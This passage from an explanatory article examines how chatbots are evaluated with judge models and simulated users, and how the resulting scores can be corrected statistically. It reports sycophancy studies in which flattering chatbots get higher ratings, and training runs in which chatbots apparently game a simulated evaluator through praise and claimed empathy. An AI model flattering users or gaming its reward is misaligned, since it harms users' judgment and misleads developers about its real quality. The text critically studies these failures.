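| Feeling reported after the session | 5 out of 5 | A questionnaire straight afterwards |
| Later well-being | A year without her brother | Asking her again, weeks or months later |

A judge model's rating usually estimates a person's own report of the session, which is itself only an indirect indicator of later well-being. In the EmoHarbor study, the best correlation between a judge model's ratings and people's own reports of mood improvement was 0.61. Suppose those reports correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure) with how people were doing three months later. If the judge model's ratings were related to later well-being only through the reports, their correlation with it would be about 0.18 (0.61 × 0.3). A judge model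 that predicted the reports perfectly would raise this to 0.3, the maximum under these assumptions.

### What ChatGPT users wrote and what they reported

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) compared expressed feelings with survey answers. The researchers, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used a language model to check more than three million conversations for 25 emotional signs. Five were broad themes, such as loneliness and dependence, and twenty were narrower cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

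The study focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud. It compared a random sample of them with "power users", who were among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. The classifiers processed written transcripts, which didn't capture users' tone of voice.

A pop-up survey of 11 questions drew 4,076 replies from the two groups. Phang and colleagues could match only about 400 respondents with classifier results, because they needed users who held most of their conversations in English. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" had more conversations with signs of loneliness or dependence, and more in which they expressed affection or sought support.

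This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise. However, the comparison uses averages for each survey answer, so it shows a trend across groups, not how often a classifier would be right about one person. The survey also asked about people's general attitude to ChatGPT, and somebody can consider it a friend but still feel worse after a particular conversation.

### A month with a chatbot

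In the accompanying trial, Phang and colleagues asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. According to the trial's main paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

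Participants reported their mood after each daily session. At the end, they also filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. These data could show whether people who had more pleasant sessions also had a better month overall, but the main analyses examined how the outcomes varied with the assigned chatbot version, the assigned topic and the time spent.

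By the end, participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less, so whether the month was good for them depends on the questionnaire. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't safely attribute either change to ChatGPT.

People who used the chatbot longer were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. People who were lonelier at the start did show more emotional cues in their conversations. Either way, the finding is a problem for satisfaction surveys that count willingness to use the chatbot again as a good sign, because a dependent user would give that item the highest rating.

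Warmth in the transcript was also a poor guide to whether the chatbot was good for users. The chatbot's messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either voice version, but when the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than text users. However, among people who used the neutral voice for longer, problematic use was higher than with text, and contact with other people was lower. The chatbot also gave more emotional cues in the engaging voice than in the neutral one, without a matching increase from users. An evaluator who scores the emotional tone of a whole conversation may therefore be scoring mostly the chatbot's manner.

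More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and those who disliked the experience may have been more likely to leave. The results cover only people who kept going for a month and were paid $100 for it.

### Ending on a brighter note

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) measured expressed feeling on its own, in conversations involving coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice. According to the study's *Appendix* (2025), a language model rated the tone of the user's first three messages and last three messages on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The difference is the sentiment change. The analysis excluded conversations with fewer than six user messages.

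On average, people ended slightly more positively than they began. An average could hide a group of conversations that spiralled downward, so Anthropic also looked at the whole distribution and found no such group. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were rare.

That is mildly reassuring, but politeness would produce some of the same pattern, since people who want support tend to open with the problem and close with thanks. The analysis also leaves out anyone who gave up after three messages, and a user who stops writing in despair may leave no negative message at the end.

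The rating prompt also tells the model to ignore what the conversation is about. For example, the model should rate "I feel such peace thinking about death" as positive. If a suicidal person became calm after deciding to die, their rating would therefore improve. The classifier is working as intended here, because Anthropic set out to measure how people express themselves and uses the result only to compare tone within conversations. The study doesn't assess long-term emotional effects.

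Anthropic tested the classifier on film reviews and tweets, where it matched the existing labels in 67.6% to 92.4% of cases. This shows that it can recognise a cheerful sentence, but researchers would have to ask users how they feel to find out whether a cheerful last message means that they feel better.

### People prefer the chatbot that takes their side

Experiments on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) provide the clearest evidence that a good rating can accompany a bad effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants were randomly assigned, half to a version of GPT-4o that took their side and half to one that disapproved of what they had done.

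| Effect of the version that took the user's side | Points on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Quality of the chatbot's responses | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +0.61 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −0.49 |

A judge model that predicted these quality ratings perfectly would score the flattering chatbot higher. The participants also weren't aware of a trade-off. They described the flattering chatbot and the other one as objective or fair about equally often.

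In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts in which an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattering replies again got higher quality ratings and made people less willing to make amends. The second experiment repeated the finding with 801 new people, and the effect on their judgment was similar whether they thought the reply came from a human or an AI. Participants in both experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the story. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

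According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people disliking an unfair critic. Nobody established who had been at fault in the live conversations, and being bullied into apologising does not help a person.

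Cheng and colleagues also relied on what participants said right after the conversation about whether they wanted to make amends. They didn't check later whether participants had done so or were glad of it. The results show that ratings can favour a chatbot that makes people more self-righteous. This seems likely to be bad for people in the long run, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Thumbs up for a harmful conversation

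Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use of Claude. They studied conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one typical case, a user asks what to write to a partner, receives a complete script and sends it word for word. In another, Claude confirms a user's belief in an elaborate conspiracy.

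Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

The results differed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments often expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and these conversations got far fewer thumbs up than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs up than average. Ratings seem to reflect only the harms that people notice, and people who hold a false belief don't realize it is false.

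These comparisons don't show that users prefer the harmful replies. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who send feedback also differ from those who don't. The labels for harm came from a language model reading transcripts, so they have many of the weaknesses of an inferred satisfaction score. For example, a reader can see that a user relied on Claude for every message to her boyfriend, but not whether this improved the relationship.

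### A hard session can be a useful one

A session can also be good for someone who gives it a low rating. In exposure therapy, a common treatment for phobias, people deliberately face what they fear. Someone afraid of flying might imagine take-off in detail, or sit in a parked plane, and leave the session shaken. A mood rating at that moment would be low even if the treatment was working.

Evaluations often penalize a chatbot when the user's mood gets worse, even if there was a good reason for it. EmoHarbor's scale for mood improvement, for example, doesn't account for why the mood got worse. A developer who used that scale to choose between two therapy chatbots would tend to choose the one that avoided painful subjects.

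In a milder example from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people liked a disapproving chatbot less, but more of them later apologised in situations where outsiders thought an apology was due.

People can give low ratings after a tough but useful session or after a chatbot insults them, so developers can't assume that a low rating reflects useful work. A single rating can't distinguish the two cases, but separate questions about mood and trust can help. A patient may feel dreadful after a session and still trust the therapist and understand why the exercise was worth doing. Averaging mood and trust into one satisfaction score hides this difference. Even with separate questions, it takes a few weeks to see whether the patient's fear has receded.

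### Training a therapist on questionnaire scores

An inaccurate score does limited damage if a developer only uses it to decide which transcripts to read. It can do much more damage as a training target, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, trained a chatbot to do motivational interviewing with simulated patients who smoked or were obese. GPT-3.5 played the patients, and with a different prompt it also filled in the questionnaires that scored the sessions. Each round of training worked as follows:

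1. At each of its turns, the chatbot being trained, Llama-2-7B, writes several possible replies.
2. In one version of the method, the program simulates the next five steps of the conversation after each reply. In the other, it scores the replies immediately.
3. GPT-3.5 rates each resulting conversation on session satisfaction and working alliance, and the program averages the two scores.
4. The program saves the replies with the highest and lowest scores as a pair, if the gap is large enough, and continues the conversation from the better one.
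5. Training on these pairs makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the better ones.

Over seven rounds with the five-step simulation, average satisfaction rose from 3.52 to 4.19 and alliance from 3.39 to 3.78. Without the simulation, satisfaction peaked at 3.97 and alliance at 3.59 in the fourth round, and about two thirds of the gain was lost by the seventh.

All the test conversations were with simulated patients, so the study doesn't show that a real smoker would be more satisfied, let alone smoke less. Part of the gain may also have come simply from practice at holding a conversation, since the original Llama-2-7B had no training in following instructions and almost any such practice should have improved it.

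A chatbot can raise its questionnaire scores a lot without helping the patient. The 17 alliance items include whether the therapist shared its feelings and whether it let the patient know when it was happy or sad. A chatbot can satisfy both by claiming to be sad about the patient's troubles. Gaining 3.3 points on each of these two items, with no other change, would raise the alliance score by 0.39, the whole improvement in the study. The satisfaction items include whether the patient learned anything, but a simulated patient has nothing to apply the lesson to.

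Baruch and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could learn to please the evaluator in superficial ways (reward hacking). They argue that using one model for both roles isn't the main source of this risk, since any automated evaluator can be exploited. They also note that their evaluator had been validated against human assessments, though the correlation was only moderate. A different evaluator could also be exploited, but because they used the same evaluator for training and for the final test, a trick that worked in training would also have raised the final result.

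### Rewarding a chatbot for simulated happiness

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B, on the emotion score from Sentient Agent as a Judge, which the simulated user updates after every reply. The training used 500 emotional-support scenarios, and the reward for each conversation was the final emotion score divided by 100. The best version also wrote out private reasoning before each reply.

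| Test | Before training | Best version after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average emotion score, emotional support | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Average emotion score, everyday chat | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Maths benchmark | 77.8 | 76.6 |

The gain was large enough to bring a small model close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 82.4, and the training hardly affected the small model's maths ability. The model also improved at everyday chat, which is encouraging because the training scenarios were about emotional support.

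However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. When Wang and colleagues tested the chatbot with a more demanding and reserved simulated user, it scored 59.6, about 20 points lower than with the familiar one, though a harder user should account for some of the drop.

After training, the chatbot also praised the user and expressed deep empathy much more often, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. Their evidence that praise and empathy worked is that the simulated user's emotion score rose afterwards, but the training rewarded the chatbot for raising that score. An equally good explanation for the rise is that DeepSeek-V3 tends to raise the score when somebody praises the character it is playing. The trained chatbots also got higher ratings on five skills, including the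 ability to offer practical solutions, but those ratings came from a judge model rather than a person.

Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" and say that its consistency helps to prevent reward hacking. The term comes from training on maths problems, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Here a program can check only that the simulated user produced the score by following its rules. If those rules give too much credit for praise, consistency makes the mistake easier to exploit, because the same trick works every time. The researchers also point out that the chatbot didn't simply learn to write longer replies, but it could still have raised its score with brief praise.

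Neither study tested its gains on people with problems of their own. In the psychiatric-interview study by Schmidgall and colleagues, the trained chatbot still had an advantage with human actors, but a smaller one than with simulated patients. There is no particular reason to expect RLVER's 66-point gain either to disappear completely or to hold in full with real users.

### How a score can rise while help falls

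Suppose that the score for a reply is the sum of two parts, help $h$ and flattery $f$, which vary independently from reply to reply and follow normal distributions. Measure everything from its average. For replies with score $s$, the expected amount of help is

$$E[h \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_f^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of help and flattery. If flattery varies twice as much as help, the fraction is one fifth. A program that selects replies with high scores then gets one part help for every four parts flattery. If each point of flattery does the user more than a quarter of a point of harm, the user ends up worse off as the score goes up.

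Flattery probably varies more in many conversations, since any model can praise a user, while good advice requires understanding the problem. A chatbot can also easily raise its rating by avoiding subjects that upset people or ending the conversation once the user sounds pleased. The sessions in Baruch and colleagues' study became shorter with training, from about 44 turns to 34. The researchers attribute this to more focused conversations, which is plausible, but sessions would also be shorter if the therapist stopped before the difficult part.

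Whether this happens in practice depends on what else the training rewards. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use during training to predict which reply people would prefer. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations designed to draw a chatbot into taking over the user's judgment. The preference model then chose the best reply from increasingly large groups of these, which imitates increasingly strong training.

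Stronger selection by the preference model barely changed the share of harmful replies. Given how users had rated such conversations, one might have feared an increase, so the result suggests that a broader training target can offset some of the effect of user approval. But selection didn't reduce harmful replies much either, and the candidate replies came from a model that had already been through safety training, which a chatbot trained only on simulated satisfaction would lack.

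## How can the scores be checked and corrected against real answers?

If some users have rated their own sessions, an evaluator can measure the judge model's average error on those sessions and subtract it from the model's other ratings. This works only for real sessions, because a simulated user has no true answer to collect. For simulated sessions, the evaluator has to compare groups of ratings, though some quicker checks can catch mistakes first.

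### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the airline has 5,200 recent chats between real passengers and its chatbot. It picks 200 at random, and those passengers rate "I felt understood" from 1 to 5. A judge model rates all 5,200 chats. Its ratings average 4.2 on the 5,000 chats that passengers didn't rate. On the other 200, its ratings average 0.5 higher than the passengers' ratings. The corrected estimate is therefore 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7.

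Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general formula for this, which in simplified notation is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \big(\bar{f}_{\text{rated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the judge model's rating of a chat, $Y$ is a passenger's own rating, and a bar marks an average. The first average covers the $N$ = 5,000 unrated chats, and the other two cover the $n$ = 200 rated ones. The estimate has no systematic error, however inaccurate the judge model is, as long as both sets of chats come from the same population and nobody used the 200 ratings to tune the judge model. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

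The variance has one term for the rated chats and one for the unrated ones. Suppose the judge model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 and its errors have a standard deviation of 1.0:

$$\frac{\sigma_{f-Y}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} = \frac{1.0^2}{200} + \frac{0.7^2}{5000} \approx 0.0051$$

The square root of this, 0.071, is the standard error. If passengers' own ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the three possible estimates compare as follows:

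| Estimate | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone, 5,000 chats | 4.20 | 0.010 | 4.18–4.22 |
| Passengers alone, 200 chats | 3.75 | 0.078 | 3.60–3.90 |
| Corrected | 3.70 | 0.071 | 3.56–3.84 |

The judge model's own average is half a point too high, although it looks by far the most precise. The corrected estimate is slightly lower than the passengers' average because the judge model gave their 200 chats 4.25 on average, compared with 4.20 for the rest. The passengers who answered had apparently had slightly better chats than usual.

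Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method, design-based supervised learning, for researchers who use language models to label documents. It gives every chat a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - g_i)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the passenger's own rating of chat $i$, $g_i$ is the prediction from a model that uses the judge's rating, $R_i$ is 1 if the passenger rated the chat and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting that chat for a rating. With 200 of 5,200 chats selected, this probability is 1 in 26. If the prediction is 4 and the passenger answers 3, the corrected value is 4 − 26 = −22. This makes no sense as a rating for one chat, but the error also has to count for 25 unrated chats, and the average over all the chats comes out right.

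The two methods make the same correction to a plain average when chats are selected at random, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The second method also lets the airline select some chats more often than others, as long as every chat has a known chance of selection above zero. For example, the airline could ask one in ten passengers whose chats the judge model scored 1 or 2, and one in fifty of the rest.

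The corrected values can also go into a regression, for example to estimate how much repeating a booking number lowers ratings. Using uncorrected labels in a regression is risky even when most of them are right. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, when labels were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

If the judge model answers yes or no, the evaluator can use its two error rates instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these rates from sessions with human labels. If $q_1$ is how often the judge model says yes when the passenger would, $q_0$ is how often it says no when the passenger would, and $p$ is its overall share of yes answers, the corrected share is

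$$\frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the judge model labels 60% of passengers as having felt understood, with $q_1$ = 0.9 and $q_0$ = 0.7. The corrected share is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

### How many human answers does this save?

In the airline example, the correction removes a large bias but only slightly reduces the number of survey answers needed. Without a judge model, it would take about 237 passengers' answers to reach a standard error of 0.071, so the model's 5,000 ratings add as much precision as 37 more survey responses would.

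The saving is small because the judge model is poor at predicting individual passengers. The standard deviations in the example determine its correlation $\rho$ with their ratings:

$$1.0^2 = 0.7^2 + 1.1^2 - 2\rho \times 0.7 \times 1.1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho \approx 0.45$$

That is also the average correlation in the EmoHarbor study when the judge models had both a profile and invented thoughts. When they had only the transcript, it was 0.33. In the airline's example, a correlation below about 0.32 would make the corrected estimate less precise than the 200 answers alone.

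A refinement avoids this problem by applying only part of the adjustment. The airline starts from the passengers' average and subtracts a fraction λ of the difference between the judge model's averages on the rated and unrated chats. The best λ here is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 3.72 and makes the 200 answers worth about 250. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a simple rule for the effective number of answers:

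$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 - R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in people's answers that the predictions explain. EmoHarbor's best correlation for mood improvement, 0.61, would make 200 answers worth about 320. Doubling their value would take a correlation of 0.71.

Actual gains in surveys have been smaller. Across 83 questions from two large US surveys, Wei and Zhu found that statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7–12% when estimating averages, while language models increased it by less. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given. None of these models had a transcript to read, so a judge model with one may do better.

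Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have collected enough answers to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. The airline probably would be if it only needed a single average. The correction is more useful when each answer is expensive to collect, as with therapy patients, or when the judge model's scores correlate unusually well with the real answers.

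A different approach accepts some bias to gain precision. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a language model's prediction as a fixed number of extra respondents, the number whose answers would give the same average squared error. Sixteen models predicted how people in various countries would answer 961 survey questions, and each was worth between 6 and 23 respondents. If that held for the airline, adding the best model's prediction to 5 real answers would be like having 28, but adding it to 200 would be like having only 223. These values are averages over many questions, though, and the worst tenth of questions caused half of the best model's squared error. The airline has only one question, about feeling understood, and can't know whether that question would fall in the worst tenth.

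### Silent passengers and new chatbots

The airline can't control which of the passengers it asks will answer. Suppose it had to ask 800 passengers to get its 200 ratings, and the judge model overrates the chats of the 600 who didn't answer by 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 for those who did. The average error is then 0.8 and the true average is 3.4, well outside the corrected interval.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a correction for this case. They train one model to predict people's ratings from in-character ratings and other information, and another to give more weight to the kinds of people and conversations that are under-represented among the answers. The estimate is valid if either model is good enough. But both models depend on recorded characteristics, so the method can't correct for passengers who stay silent because of an annoyance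 that appears in neither the chat nor their profile.

Surveys about AI have this problem when people who like AI are more willing to take part. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running survey, still in development, in which people answer some questions, language models fill in others, and later rounds check the models' guesses. In a pilot with 1,201 people in Germany, 69% said they would probably take part, compared with 83% for an ordinary panel. Those willing to join had a more positive attitude to AI than those who weren't. If the same people rated chatbots, their ratings would correct the judge model towards the opinions of people who view AI more favourably.

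A correction can also stop working when the chatbot changes. Suppose the judge model overrates the old chatbot by 0.5 points and a new one, with curter replies, by 0.9:

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model's average | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Corrected with the old chatbot's error | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Corrected with each chatbot's own error | 3.7 | 3.5 |

A judge model's scores can favour a new chatbot that passengers rate lower than the old one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal in real data, where judge models marked two language models' answers to exam questions as right or wrong. In biology, one judge's value of $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models could give a confidently negative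 estimate of the difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. Fiedler recommends checking the judge's error rates separately for each system, although this requires much of the work that a shared correction would avoid.

Rating every version separately gets expensive for a developer who releases one a week. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use labels from related tasks to improve the judge's predictions, then correct the predictions for each task with that task's own few labels. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict which questions will have the most variable errors, so that more people can answer those questions.

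### Simulated sessions need a parallel group

None of these corrections can be applied to a simulated session by itself, because it has no real answer $Y_i$. Measuring the judge model's error on real chats and subtracting it from the ratings of simulated ones doesn't solve this, because the two sets of chats come from different populations, which violates the method's main assumption. In the earlier example, with a conversation error of 0.7 and a reading error of 0.4, simulated passengers scored 4.1 and real ones 3.0. Subtracting the reading error gives 3.7, which is still too high by the 0.7 conversation error.

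The airline instead needs a parallel group of real people who attempt the same tasks with the same chatbot and fill in the same questionnaire. Zhou and colleagues' 451 participants were such a group for one customer-service agent. If a judge model also rates the group's transcripts, the airline can separate the conversation error from the reading error. It should compare the spread of the ratings as well as the averages, since models tend to use less of the scale than people do.

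Subtracting the difference between the simulated and human averages from the simulated average just gives back the human average. Simulated sessions can add precision only if each one predicts the rating of a particular person. The airline could build a persona for each participant, simulate that person's session and treat the resulting rating as the prediction $f$. In SimulatorArena, ratings produced this way had a correlation of at most 0.36 with individual users' ratings, even though the profiles came from the same conversations they were meant to predict. A correlation of 0.36 would add about as much precision as a 15% larger human sample.

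The parallel group is more useful for finding out whether simulated users put chatbots in the right order. This takes several chatbots, because random scores would put three in the correct order one time in six, but five only one time in 120. The chatbots also have to differ enough for people to tell them apart. With 200 people per chatbot and a standard deviation of 1.1, the standard error of a difference is 0.11, so people's ratings can't reliably order two chatbots less than about 0.2 points apart.

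If the airline has human ratings for only the old chatbot, it can add the simulated difference to them. Suppose real passengers give the old chatbot 3.0, and simulated passengers give the old one 4.1 and the new one 4.4. The estimate for the new chatbot is 3.3. Bang and colleagues call this an anchor and show when it helps. If the two errors are equally large and have correlation $\rho$, anchoring multiplies the prediction's worth in respondents by

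$$\frac{1}{2(1-\rho)}$$

This is 2.5 at a correlation of 0.8, but at correlations below 0.5 the anchor makes the estimate worse. Training a chatbot on simulated users is likely to lower the correlation. In the psychiatric-interview study, the trained version led by 0.34 with simulated patients and by 0.21 with human actors, so an anchored estimate would have been 0.13 too high.

Real results can also go into the prompt. On recent US poll questions, the best model in the study by Bang and colleagues was as informative as 31 respondents without real results, and as informative as about 50 when its prompt included the results for half of the other questions in the same poll. Adding twelve other models was equivalent to only 1.5 more respondents. But for questions that pollsters had repeated within five weeks, the previous result alone was as informative as 286 respondents. If the chatbot hasn't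 changed, last month's passenger survey may well be a better guide than any simulation.

A company with no users yet can't recruit a sample of them. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (Maiorano, 2026) tried public complaints as a substitute. Personas described where they got stuck in an app and answered satisfaction questions, and the study compared their complaints with those in app reviews and support tweets. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the overlap with reviews of the Gojek app was 0.128, and resampling the data showed that such estimates were unstable. Even a high overlap would only show that the personas complain about the right sorts of things, and wouldn't validate their satisfaction scores, because the reviewers never answered the satisfaction questions.

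### Checks that need no real answers

Several tests on the simulation itself can expose a faulty score, but even if a score passes all of them, real passengers might not agree with it.

| Check | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score each transcript several times | Single ratings are too random | A bias that recurs every time |
| Change the judge and simulator models | The result depends on one model | Errors that the models share |
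| Include deliberately bad chatbots | The score misses gross failures | Whether it detects small differences |
| Use personas that should react differently | The score ignores who the user is | Whether the reactions are the right size |
| Add reversed items | The model agrees with any statement | Whether its consistent answers are correct |
| Hide or swap the chatbots' names | The score favours a name | A preference for a recognisable style |

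Repeated scoring removes little error when the errors are strongly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), judge models chose the better of two answers. A single vote from a small Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right 48.2%. The errors in repeated votes from the Qwen3 models correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. Averaging $K$ ratings whose errors correlate at $\rho$ leaves a fraction $\rho + (1-\rho)/K$ of the error variance, so averaging five ratings with a correlation of 0.95 leaves 96% of the variance.

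Using models from different developers doesn't make the errors independent either. Yang and colleagues found that mixed groups of judges also did worse than independent voters would. In the survey study by Bang and colleagues, when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, so the airline could pair each of two simulator models with each of two judge models. If its new chatbot wins only when the simulator and judge come from the same developer, the airline shouldn't trust the result.

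In the therapy simulation, only one of the four AI therapists scored significantly higher than the deliberately harmful one on the long alliance questionnaire, so the simulation partly failed the seemingly easy test of detecting a bad chatbot. A harder test would add faults gradually, with one chatbot that asks for the booking number twice and another that asks four times, and check that ratings fall at each step. The evaluator has to decide in advance whether faults that passengers wouldn't notice should count.

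To test personas, the airline can keep the transcript fixed and tell the judge model that Ruth is flying either to a funeral or on holiday. Her rating of a chat that ends "Enjoy your trip!" should differ between the two. If it does, the persona has an effect, but a two-point difference could be far too large. Realistic-looking answers don't show that the size of the effect is right either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) checked the same simulated people for both realism and accurate effects, and found that their answers could relate to one another as real answers do yet still get the effect of an intervention wrong.

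Reversed items work best when they are close to opposites, such as "I felt understood" and "The chatbot misunderstood me". "I had to repeat myself" is a weaker test, because a passenger may have repeated themselves and still felt understood in the end.

Hiding names deals with only one of many possible biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judge models for 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for longer answers, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) were highly susceptible to several. If the judge model compares two chats side by side, the evaluator should also swap their order. The swap changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better judges that Yang and colleagues tested.

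Style is harder to hide. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), comparisons alone can't separate the quality of an answer from a judge's preference for a style of presentation, however many the evaluator collects. The evaluator can test for such a preference with a few trusted human labels, or by showing the judge the same content in two styles. The airline could rewrite its chatbot's replies to be wordier without adding information, and any rise in the rating would come from the style.

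### When changing the chatbot changes the user

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulated comparison of two chatbots is often not a perfectly controlled experiment, even though the same personas talk to both, because the chatbot can change who the simulated user is.

A persona leaves out most of a person, and the model playing the user fills in the rest from everything it has read so far, including the chatbot's replies. In the paper's example, the persona is a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may play a serious athlete, since serious athletes are more likely to have such conversations in real life. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may play somebody less active. One of these men may be easier to please than the other for reasons unrelated to the quality of the coaching,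 even though both started from the same description.

In symbols, let $A$ be the chatbot, $L$ the written persona, $X$ the traits that the persona leaves out, and $Y$ the rating. The simulation produces

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x, L]\;P(X=x \mid A=a, L)$$

In a randomised experiment with real people, the last factor would be $P(X=x \mid L)$, which is the same for both chatbots. Suppose frequent flyers rate both of the airline's chatbots 3 and occasional flyers rate both 4. The first chatbot uses airline jargon, so 80% of its simulated passengers become frequent flyers, compared with 30% for the second. The first chatbot averages 3.2 and the second 3.7, although each kind of passenger likes them equally.

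To detect this, Lin and colleagues ask simulated users about things the chatbot can't have changed, such as their race or citizenship. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation and compare the answers across the two conditions. The airline could ask how often the passenger flew last year. Drift is measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two conditions in the share of users giving each answer. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and is 0.5 in the example. Small samples produce some apparent drift by chance, so the airline should also compare two runs with the same chatbot.

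The researchers tested this in an opinion survey with leading statements and in conversations where an assistant praised or criticized a book or film. They found substantial drift in most of the models that played users, though two small or older models drifted very little in the film conversations.

Their remedy is to ask simulated users in both conditions about a trait the persona doesn't state, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona for both conditions and run the experiment again. Questions closely related to the topic usually reduced the drift. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased it, and for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the remedy barely reduced the drift in the conversations. The measured effect of the assistant or statement changed over the first few rounds and then settled. The study had no human results for comparison, so it's unknown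 whether the effect settled on the right value.

Adding detail can also skew how a simulated person behaves. Gui and Toubia described the same problem earlier, in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), and found that simulated people give too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions. For example, a passenger whose persona specifies two flights a year may bring up her inexperience in every message.

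*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) responds that people in experiments also fill in missing details, and may do so differently in each condition. This is a fair point about beliefs, since a passenger who gets a curt reply may conclude that the airline is short of staff, and that conclusion is part of the reply's real effect. But the reply can't change how many flights she took last year. If the number of flights that simulated passengers report depends on which chatbot they talked to, the airline is comparing different passengers as well as different chatbots.
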